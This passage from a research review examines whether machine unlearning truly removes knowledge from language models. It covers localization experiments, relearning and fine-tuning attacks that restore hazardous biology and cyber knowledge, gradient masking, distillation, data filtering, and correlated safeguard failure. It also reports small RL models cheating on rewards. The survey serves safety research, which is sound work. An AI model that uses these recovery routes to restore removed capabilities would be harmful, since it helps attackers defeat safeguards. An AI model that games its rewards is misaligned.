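Causal tracing might also simply be a bad way to find knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got around this problem by choosing the storage place themselves. They worked with value vectors, each of which is what one MLP neuron writes to the residual stream when it is active, and with questions and answers about fictional authors. The experiment had three steps:

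1. Train a model on the retain set only. This model has never seen the forget set, so it serves as the ideal result.
2. Teach it the forget set while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set, updating either those same vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere.

Knowing where the knowledge was stored made no reliable difference to unlearning. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models, with five random seeds each, and every comparison had a p-value above 0.3. When they also trained the MLP outputs directly to match those of the ideal model, updating the wrong vectors worked about as well as updating the right ones.

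They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of parameters. Updates in several places could change the model's behaviour, but the storage itself was not redundant, because they had put the new knowledge in a single region. An update elsewhere could cancel the effect of that knowledge without erasing it, and tests of the model's outputs would not reveal the difference.

### Writing personal data into known weights

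In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether removed knowledge returned in models where they knew which weights had stored it. They continued training two open OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Data about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three supplied the retain set.

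The team then unlearned one type of data at a time: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers or driver's licence numbers. They tested SimNPO and two methods that first locate the knowledge. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits MLP layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to pick modules where the forget and retain sets require different changes.

To measure how precisely each method targeted the forget set's weights, the team scored every weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed what the weight had learned. Precision is the AUC of these scores for distinguishing the forget set's weights from the rest, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team tried several scoring rules and reported each method's best result.

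On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO reached 0.515, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex both reached 0.500. The figures were almost the same for the larger model and the other types of data. Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle", which used plain gradient difference but could update only the weights assigned to the forget set, and it reached 0.915.

SimNPO's poor targeting was hard to detect from its outputs. Before any attempt at recovery, the smaller model reproduced only 17.7% of the tokens in the email addresses it was meant to forget after SimNPO, compared with 63.2% after AlphaEdit and 1.6% with the oracle. In the larger model, however, SimNPO lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by almost 29 points, while the oracle lowered it by 1.5.

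The team trained the unlearned models on other people's personal data, then repeatedly asked them for the forgotten details. Large parts of the forget set came back in models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and some of it came back with SimNPO. The oracle leaked email addresses less than any other model.

The oracle's advantage had exceptions. SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, a result the team could not explain. The oracle and SimNPO also leaked data about largely the same people, so some items may be hard to remove however precisely a method targets them.

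### What the oracle does and doesn't show

The oracle provides good evidence that poor targeting can let knowledge return. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of targeting, because it used a different training objective from SimNPO. The random masks also put methods that select whole layers or modules at a disadvantage, since any large module contains weights from every group. AlphaEdit and MemFlex could target knowledge more precisely in a model that stores related facts close together. However, Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the components that each of these methods can edit and found no improvement.

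Because Boglioni and colleagues fixed in advance where the knowledge would be stored, their experiment shows what happens when removal misses that place, not how redundantly an ordinary model stores what it learns. If GPT-J stores a fact in five places, an edit that precisely targets one of them could still fail. The team acknowledges that storage in ordinary dense models may not be very localised. Still, knowledge came back even though they had confined it to known weights, so scattered copies aren't needed to explain a return.

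The oracle also worked without a circuit. It used only a list of individual weights, scattered at random through the network, with no account of what any of them computed. In earlier trials, assigning whole attention heads and neurons to each group worked about as well for memorising the data. Knowing where information is stored can therefore be enough to remove it lastingly, even without knowing how the network uses it. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary model, though, and understanding how the model recalls facts might be one way to get closer to it.

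The results of Lee and colleagues and of Boglioni and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both found that a method can change a model's outputs without changing the right weights. The benefit of targeting those weights appeared mainly when Boglioni and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge, which Lee and colleagues had not set out to test.

### When the storage place is not the best place to edit

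A third controlled experiment complicates the case for intervening where a fact is stored. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a seven-billion-parameter model synthetic facts through known sets of parameters. Their method located the facts very accurately, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale that Boglioni and colleagues used. Yet the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts.

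Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights alone, was the better choice for 35 of the 36. The type of edit therefore mattered much more than where the model had stored the fact. The best weights to update also depended on the training objective. When Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of weights for NPO and SimNPO, the two sets shared only about 14% of their combined members.

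However, they scored each edit by how much the model forgot minus the damage to everything else, and left stronger recovery attempts to future work. An edit can score well by hiding a fact without removing it, provided it does little other damage. This is a reason not to treat a map of where facts are stored as a complete plan for unlearning, but it doesn't refute the oracle's resistance to recovery.

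### Editing where the model looks facts up

Guo and colleagues chose which parts of the model to target based on what different parts do. Earlier research had divided factual recall into stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the internal state. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

To find the lookup layers, the team trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state after each layer. The layers where accuracy rose sharply were the ones adding the information. The team then edited three models with seven to nine billion parameters, assigning a wrong sport to each of 16 or 64 athletes at a time.

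For comparison, they also edited weights chosen by causal tracing, which measures only effects on the output. After retraining on half of the edited athletes, those models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, a format the team had not used for editing.

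After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. This suggests that the edits had mostly changed the extraction stage, so the model still looked up the old answer but no longer output it. After edits at the lookup layers, the probes found less of the old answer and more of the new one.

This is strong evidence that suppression is one cause of the return and that better targeting is a partial remedy. Guo and colleagues knew which layers did the lookup, but not which neurons mattered or how those neurons worked together. Their result therefore supports using some mechanistic knowledge, but it doesn't show that a developer needs a complete circuit.

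*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces (2025)* supports the same explanation with a different method. It identifies "concept vectors", sets of parameters that encode particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract.

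### Changes that training easily reverses

Xiao and colleagues propose an explanation for why retraining undoes suppression so quickly. They recorded a model's internal states on the forget set and found the directions along which those states vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

Standard unlearning mainly moved the states along the dominant directions. Retraining then reversed most of that movement, often over 90% of it, but reversed much less of the movement along minor directions. Using a simplified linear model of training, they derive an approximate rule:

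share recovered along a direction ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × number of retraining steps)

The constant c depends on the training setup. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second. The derivation assumes that the retraining data vary in much the same directions as the forget set, so retraining on very different data might not follow the rule.

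This suggests making the model forget along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues tried this with multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The original model answered 57.6% correctly, and guessing would give about 25%. The basic method they used, MLP Breaking, pushes MLP outputs away from their original values. They combined it with an existing technique, CIR, which removes the dominant directions from each weight update, and with their own change to the loss.

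| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With the new loss | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The new loss did little on its own and much more when combined with CIR. Testing a model without retraining it can be misleading. The models in the first and last rows scored almost the same after unlearning, but after retraining, one regained nearly all its knowledge and the other only a small part.

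On this account, the knowledge returns because the unlearning changed the model in a way that ordinary training can easily reverse. This explanation doesn't rely on redundant copies and is compatible with the knowledge being stored in one place or many.

### Knowledge that is hard to separate

Entanglement is the degree to which the unwanted knowledge shares structure with the model's other knowledge. To test its effect, Wybitul and colleagues trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia. They used gradient masking to separate biology from other topics to different degrees, then applied the same three unlearning methods to every model.

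At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other topics as the best-separated models under two of the three methods. Under the third, it lost only about 1.3 times as much, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment did not measure recovery, but entanglement may still help capabilities return indirectly, because a developer who wants to protect other knowledge has to stop the removal sooner or make gentler changes.

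Strong connections to other knowledge can make a fact easier to recall without protecting it from unlearning. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators. Before unlearning, models recalled highly connected facts more often than less connected ones, but the paper reports that they recalled them less often afterwards.

Circuits can help predict which facts will resist. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, found circuits for examples that were easy to unlearn and for examples that were hard. They then scored other examples by comparing circuits:

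difficulty = (1 − similarity to the easy circuit) ÷ [(1 − similarity to the easy circuit) + (1 − similarity to the hard circuit)]

An example whose circuit has a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard circuit gets a score of 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to forget. Easy examples tended to use short paths in the earlier layers, while hard ones tended to use longer paths that reached deeper into the model.

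Replacing the usual forget set with one of high-scoring examples lowered the effectiveness of unlearning by an average of 14.1 points, from 57.8 to 43.7, and did slightly more damage to retained knowledge. A circuit can therefore be useful for unlearning even if it isn't unique, since the score requires only a rough resemblance. But the study measured initial forgetting, so it doesn't show that facts with deep circuits are more likely to return later.

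### Facts the model can work out again

Some removed facts come back because a model can infer them from facts it retains. For example, if a developer removes the country where a person was born but not the city, the model can infer the country from the city. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning algorithms on three models and found that removed facts could be recovered through this kind of reasoning. Sometimes questions that required several steps recovered them more easily than direct questions did.

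*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes mapping the facts from which a model could reconstruct the target fact, then unlearning a set of them that breaks every chain of inference to the target while leaving unrelated knowledge in place. This led to deeper forgetting than unlearning the target alone. Li and colleagues raised a similar problem about circuits, where removing a capability requires cutting every sufficient path, but here the paths run through facts instead of components. Even a complete circuit for recalling the target fact might not include these paths.

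Inference from a model's remaining knowledge can't explain every return of a removed capability. A person's driver's licence number can't be inferred from other facts about them, so if an unlearned model reproduces an invented person's number, it must have kept some trace of it. Broad capabilities are harder to judge. A model that can no longer answer questions about dangerous pathogens but still knows ordinary biology could work out some of the answers from that knowledge, and a relearning test may not distinguish this from recovering a hidden memory.

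### Concentrated effects with a long tail

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) comes closest to testing circuit-guided removal on hazardous knowledge. Its method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same subject. LOCUS ranks modules by noising and denoising between the two prompts, then edits selected weights in the highest-ranked modules, avoiding changes that would harm other abilities.

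In three models with up to eight billion parameters, the top 20% of modules accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, and the top 40% for 70% to 79%. The capability was therefore concentrated, but the rest of the effect was spread over many other modules. Das and Roy reject the idea of a strictly localised circuit.

Editing a small share of the weights was still effective. In the largest model, changing 1% of the weights lowered average accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Changing 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points, and the model kept 91.8% of its general performance.

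Das and Roy then retrained models that different unlearning methods had all left at about 40% accuracy. The LOCUS models recovered more slowly than the others but still recovered a good deal, and the paper describes their recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

The long tail might contain alternative routes that retraining strengthens. It might equally consist of modules that each add a little to the answer and can't substitute for one another, as in the circuits Gao and Gao studied. Ranking modules one at a time can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it could miss a dormant backup.

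A more direct test of redundancy would be to store the same facts in two separate, known sets of weights, erase one set, and measure what the model can still recall from the other. Boglioni and colleagues' training method could be adapted for this, since it keeps six groups of data in six separate sets of weights. If the facts came back much faster than in a model that had stored only one copy, redundancy would explain part of the return that poor targeting and suppression do not.

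## Can training make a capability easier to remove cleanly?

The oracle in the LACUNA experiment resisted recovery largely because Boglioni and colleagues had chosen in advance which weights would store the personal data. Developers can similarly choose where a network stores a whole subject, such as biology. They can also train a new network to imitate a model that has unlearned the subject, or keep the subject out of the training data. In most experiments, the removed knowledge then takes longer to relearn than it does after standard unlearning, but it can still come back, sometimes for less than $100 of computing time.

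### Reserving weights for one subject

For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error. Normally any text can change any weight, so knowledge of biology may end up in many places at once. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits which weights a given text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking:

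1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.
2. On text labelled as belonging to the subject, run the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
3. On text labelled as safe, set the reserved weights to zero and update the others, so that the network learns to work without the reserved part.
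4. On unlabelled text, train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The original method stopped the error signal from travelling back through the masked parts of the network, which disturbed learning elsewhere. It also let the unwanted text change some weights that stayed in the model. Selective gradient masking computes every gradient normally and then discards the ones for weights outside the reserved part.

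In the fourth step, unlabelled text about the subject can still change any weight, but in practice most of what the model learns from it seems to end up in the reserved weights. Once labelled examples have made those weights specialise, similar text produces larger gradients there, even without a label. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this effect and called it absorption.

Shilov and colleagues tested it on small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much the finished model had learned from it:

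leakage = Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data

In one run, the training data contained 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of these two numbers, called leakage, was 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, which is encouraging, although all of these models were tiny.

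Masking therefore prevents labelled text from creating a second copy of the knowledge elsewhere in the network, and the low leakage suggests that unlabelled text adds little of that knowledge there either.

### Relearning biology

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared masking against two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They also applied RMU, the standard unlearning method that disrupts internal states, to a model trained on the full dataset.

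They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had.

| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens needed | Cost on general topics | Cost on neighbouring sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
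| Masking | 350 | 92 million | 5–6% | 38% |

A figure of 5% means the model performs like an ordinary one trained with 5% less computing power. The figures for the filters are negative on general topics because the filtered models were trained with the same computing power on more text about those topics.

The whole dataset contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model needed further training on about two thirds of that amount to catch up, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. After RMU, a tenth of the dataset's biology text was enough.

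Masking was no harder to undo than strict filtering, and its lead over weak filtering was small. Some of its resistance might come from the model being slightly worse overall. To check, the team fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general performance matched the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but it recovered faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

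Masking can also work by keeping the model from learning the subject well. Even before the team zeroed the reserved weights, the masked model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing power. A looser version of masking produced a model equivalent to one trained with 30% less computing power before the weights were zeroed and 88% less afterwards. That version would suit a developer who wants to give trusted users a model with the capability and everyone else a model without it.

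Masking's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling errors better. In the bilingual experiments, filtering matched masking only when the classifier found all the Spanish. When the classifier missed some, the masked models usually retained much less Spanish than the filtered ones, but they were also somewhat worse at English.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and developers can switch off any module after training. With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to five billion parameters.

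When half the labels were missing from the data for an 800-million-parameter model, filtering left it as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computing power. With GRAM, the figure was 60%, which is a clear improvement but still leaves much of the capability in place. The relearning tests used only about half a million tokens per subject, so they are weak evidence of how well the removal would hold up against a determined attacker.

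### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

A developer who has already trained a model can use distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first make the teacher unlearn a capability by a standard method, then train a randomly initialized student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

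The student never receives the teacher's weights, so if a capability survives in those weights but no longer affects the outputs, the student can't learn it from the teacher. The same should be true of a dormant backup, as long as the distillation text doesn't activate it.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of leftover weights. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model itself and a model with random initial weights, to match the oracle's outputs. Both matched it almost perfectly, but when the team trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the other student was about as slow as the oracle. The result was the same for similar models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

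Both students had learned to behave like the same oracle, so the ability to infer removed knowledge from related knowledge can't easily explain this difference. The formerly bilingual student must have kept something useful in its weights. The experiment doesn't show whether that was a redundant copy or a single copy whose effect the training had suppressed, but starting from fresh weights removes either.

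Developers don't normally have a perfect oracle, so the team repeated the test with teachers that had unlearned Korean or arithmetic by three standard methods. Distillation slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for arithmetic with an RMU teacher, which solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The best arithmetic teacher solved 80% and 1.3%, respectively. How well the method works therefore depends partly on how well the teacher has unlearned.

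Training a student from scratch is expensive. In a cheaper variant called UNDO, Lee, Foote and colleagues damage a copy of the unlearned model instead of starting with random weights:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

If α is 0, the model doesn't change, and if α and β are both 1, it becomes a newly initialized network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. UNDO then trains the damaged copy to match the undamaged model. More damage makes the capability harder to relearn, but repairing the rest of the model takes longer. At the strongest setting, a model treated with UNDO resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining took and needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

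UNDO was less successful on a model the team hadn't trained. It slowed the return of hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing that return and preserving general knowledge. The team suspects it did too little distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

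### Leaving the subject out of the training data

Filtering is the simplest of these methods and the one tested at the largest scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

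The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the internal states harmful text produces, made it harder for the models to use such information. Despite its name, the method doesn't require finding a circuit. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning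 together with a prompt that contained the answer.

The protection that filtering gives also depends on how much an attacker can spend. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, but they expect the data to be harder to obtain. Their fine-tuning text came from the WMDP datasets and tests, which cost more than $200,000 to create.

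Maiwald and colleagues tested the case where the data are available. They trained models with up to three billion parameters to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This hurt performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models, and hardly affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model.

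### What document filters miss

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered tokens because a document filter can leave medical sentences in a news story or a history book. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better in larger models.

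The largest model also needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to relearn the capability after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Weak filtering therefore does not always have the large advantage over RMU that it had in the Wikipedia experiment.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported that developers can strengthen a document filter by also training against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model with about one billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model:

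| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The suppressed model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as the model with filtering alone. Among the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, it needed only three times as much. General performance barely changed, but the suppressed model was worse at biology than the unfiltered one.

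Even the largest of these budgets, 2.09 million tokens, is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining and far below the 85 million that the weakly filtered Wikipedia model needed. The choice of text may explain part of this gap. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but tested them on research papers, so a little fine-tuning could have improved the score by teaching the style of the papers. The results are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for how much protection any of them gives.

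### Labels instead of circuits

The knowledge is hardest to remove when a developer has to edit a finished network and keep most of its weights. Masking, filtering and distillation don't require finding every redundant copy. Masking limits where the knowledge can form, filtering can keep it from forming, and distillation discards the old weights.

However, starting as early as possible isn't always best. Glarou and Jaggi found that medicine was harder to relearn when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining than when it began at the start, although in their larger models the late start did more damage to biology. Perhaps timing matters less than continuing ordinary training alongside the suppression, so that the network can rebuild what it needs without the unwanted knowledge.

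None of these methods requires understanding a circuit. Masking needs labelled text and a set of reserved weights, but the developer doesn't have to know what those weights compute. Filtering needs a classifier, and distillation needs only the teacher's outputs. Interpretability can still help with the labels. Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into more interpretable features, to find medical tokens for training their classifier. Using sparse autoencoders this way takes much less compute than training weight-sparse transformers to get readable circuits.

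### Choosing what to remove in advance

Masking and filtering require developers to choose the unwanted subject before training. If they discover a dangerous capability afterwards, they have to train the model again. Distillation lets them choose at any time what the teacher unlearns, but training a new student takes about as much compute as another training run.

The choice doesn't have to include every example, because absorption lets masking and GRAM work with incomplete labels. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for unwanted behaviour. They applied gradient routing while training small models to earn rewards in simple tasks, some of which the models could cheat on. Labelling some forms of cheating was enough to suppress others that their monitor couldn't detect. But the researchers still had to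 know that cheating was a problem and recognise some of it.

Developers could also reserve weights for a long list of subjects as a precaution. Roland and colleagues trained a small model with up to 20 separate modules on children's stories. The model performed much worse on removed topics than on retained ones, although the gap narrowed slightly as the number of modules grew. This approach helps with risks that developers can name but are unsure about, but not with capabilities that nobody has thought of.

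### Capabilities that don't come apart

The objection that some capabilities can't be separated from useful ones is harder to answer. Biology is harder to tell apart from medicine than Korean is from English, or viral proteins are from non-viral ones. Masking biology made the Wikipedia model as weak in neighbouring sciences as an ordinary model trained with 38% less computing power. Even the weak filter, which removed no articles from those sciences, weakened the model there as much as a 7% cut in computing power would. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate wanted and unwanted capabilities that overlap substantially.

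General skills are a more extreme case, because a model learns to plan, write code or persuade people from text on almost every subject. There is no small set of documents to filter out or route to a few reserved weights. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works durably only for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In other researchers' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust to certain attacks, possibly because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

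The filtered models lacked specialist knowledge of biological threats, but when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, they could still read and apply it. Removing that ability as well would make them much less useful for ordinary science, which limits what removal can achieve.

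## Does redundancy make networks, and their safety behaviour, more resilient?

The redundancy that makes a behaviour hard to remove can also keep a network working when it loses parts to a fault or to pruning, which developers use to make models smaller. Several copies can also reduce noise. If four components estimate the same quantity with independent errors of similar size, averaging their estimates halves the typical error.

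That benefit disappears if all four make the same error. Suppose several attention heads copy a name to the output, and all of them rely on one earlier signal to choose the name. If a confusing sentence corrupts that signal, every head copies the wrong name, so the extra heads don't help as they would if only one head were lost.

### Identical copies and different parts

Biologists distinguish redundancy in the narrow sense (identical parts) from degeneracy (different parts that can do the same job). *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* credits Edelman and Gally with introducing the term "degeneracy" for cells in 2001. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat with two engines to a boat with sails and oars. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, but the oars still work when there is no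 wind for the sails. Similarly, cells can produce energy through glycolysis or oxidative phosphorylation, and only the second needs oxygen.

According to *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and evolution, identical copies protect a system against only a very specific type of variation. Parts that differ from one another can cover more kinds of failure, but they are less reliable substitutes because, as *Networked buffering* notes, they respond alike only under some conditions.

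Research on neural networks usually calls both arrangements redundancy. The eight backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are closer to degeneracy, since they behave differently from one another in the intact model. In OpenAI's weight-sparse model, two attention layers write nearly the same bracket-counting signal, which makes them closer to identical copies.

### Training with parts missing

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout leads to backups, and a calculation shows why it could. Suppose dropout switches off each neuron 15% of the time. A behaviour that depends on one neuron then fails in 15% of training steps. If either of two neurons is enough, it fails in only 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of them. The backup lowers the average error, so training favours it.

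Developers can also drop whole layers at random during training, but networks often tolerate losing a layer even without such training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer except the first hardly affected a transformer's predictions. Earlier research found the same in image networks where each layer adds its output to a running sum, but not in networks without such a sum. When every layer only adds to a sum, deleting one leaves all the earlier contributions in place. The Hydra effect didn't depend on dropout either, so dropout is at most one of several causes of redundancy.

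### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several language models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without further training, and those with more layers were more robust. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) measured how many layers a model can lose. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge held up until the researchers had removed a certain fraction of the layers, then fell to the level of guessing. That fraction differed between models, and fine-tuning the damaged models changed it only slightly.

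Removing layers harms longer answers more than shorter ones. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and had models solve maths problems, write code and summarise text. Removing some layers made little difference, but removing others sharply lowered the maths and coding scores. A small loss of accuracy may not change a multiple-choice answer, but one mistake can ruin a calculation with many steps.

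How researchers test layers also matters. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compares two tests. *Replacement* overwrites one layer with a copy of another, so the overwritten layer's computation is lost. *Interchange* swaps the positions of two layers, so both still run. Garcia measures the damage using KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move further from the original.

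In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, replacement caused a divergence below 0.10 for 98 of the 276 pairs of layers. The most interchangeable layers were in the first half of the network, but every pair that included the first or last layer had a divergence above 2. Averages can hide occasional large errors, since the best pair had a mean divergence of 0.036 but reached 0.25 on one prompt.

In Qwen3-8B, the interchange and replacement tests marked different layers as safe to remove, and removing the layers chosen by the interchange test did several times less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to about equally good choices.

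None of these tests directly measures whether one layer can take over another's function. If a model tolerates swapping two layers, their order matters little, but the model may still need both. If it tolerates losing a layer, that layer may have contributed little on the test text. AI Frontiers' sceptical commentary relied on models' robustness to layer removal to argue that single components reveal little. That robustness is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, and it doesn't hold for every task.

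### Overlapping effects in Geneformer

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity from about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features that sparse autoencoders had found in the model, with seven of the groups each drawn from a single biological process such as cell division, and ablated the features one at a time, in pairs and all together. The comparison uses a simple ratio:

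ratio = effect of ablating the features together ÷ sum of their separate effects

The ratio averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three. At a ratio of 0.59, ablating three features that each have an effect of 1 when ablated alone would have a combined effect of about 1.8 instead of 3. In most groups, ablating the third feature added almost nothing once the first two were ablated. Kendiukhov concludes that each feature carries a largely redundant copy of the same information.

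However, the IOI backups show the opposite pattern, since ablating them together with the name movers did more damage than the separate ablations combined. A ratio below 1 means the effects overlap, which can happen without any spare parts. Suppose feature A feeds feature B, which feeds feature C, with no other route. Ablating any one of them removes the whole effect, and so does ablating all three, so the ratio is one third.

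Geneformer's features could form such chains, since each group contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11. Features with opposite effects would also lower the ratio, because their effects partly cancel when a researcher ablates them together. The results are good evidence that the features' effects overlap, but they don't show that the model can withstand losing them.

In another experiment, Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 active features in one layer, one at a time, and counted the later features that each ablation clearly changed. The median was 284, but 72 features each affected more than 1,000. Kendiukhov suggests that the model might tolerate losing most features but still be fragile if someone targets these 72. The study didn't test this, but the difference between random and targeted damage matters for safety because an attacker can choose which features to damage.

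### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a system has two safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. The chance that both fail is:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If the failures are independent, the second safeguard still fails in 10% of the cases where the first fails, so both fail 1% of the time. If everything that defeats the first safeguard also defeats the second, both fail 10% of the time and the second adds no protection.

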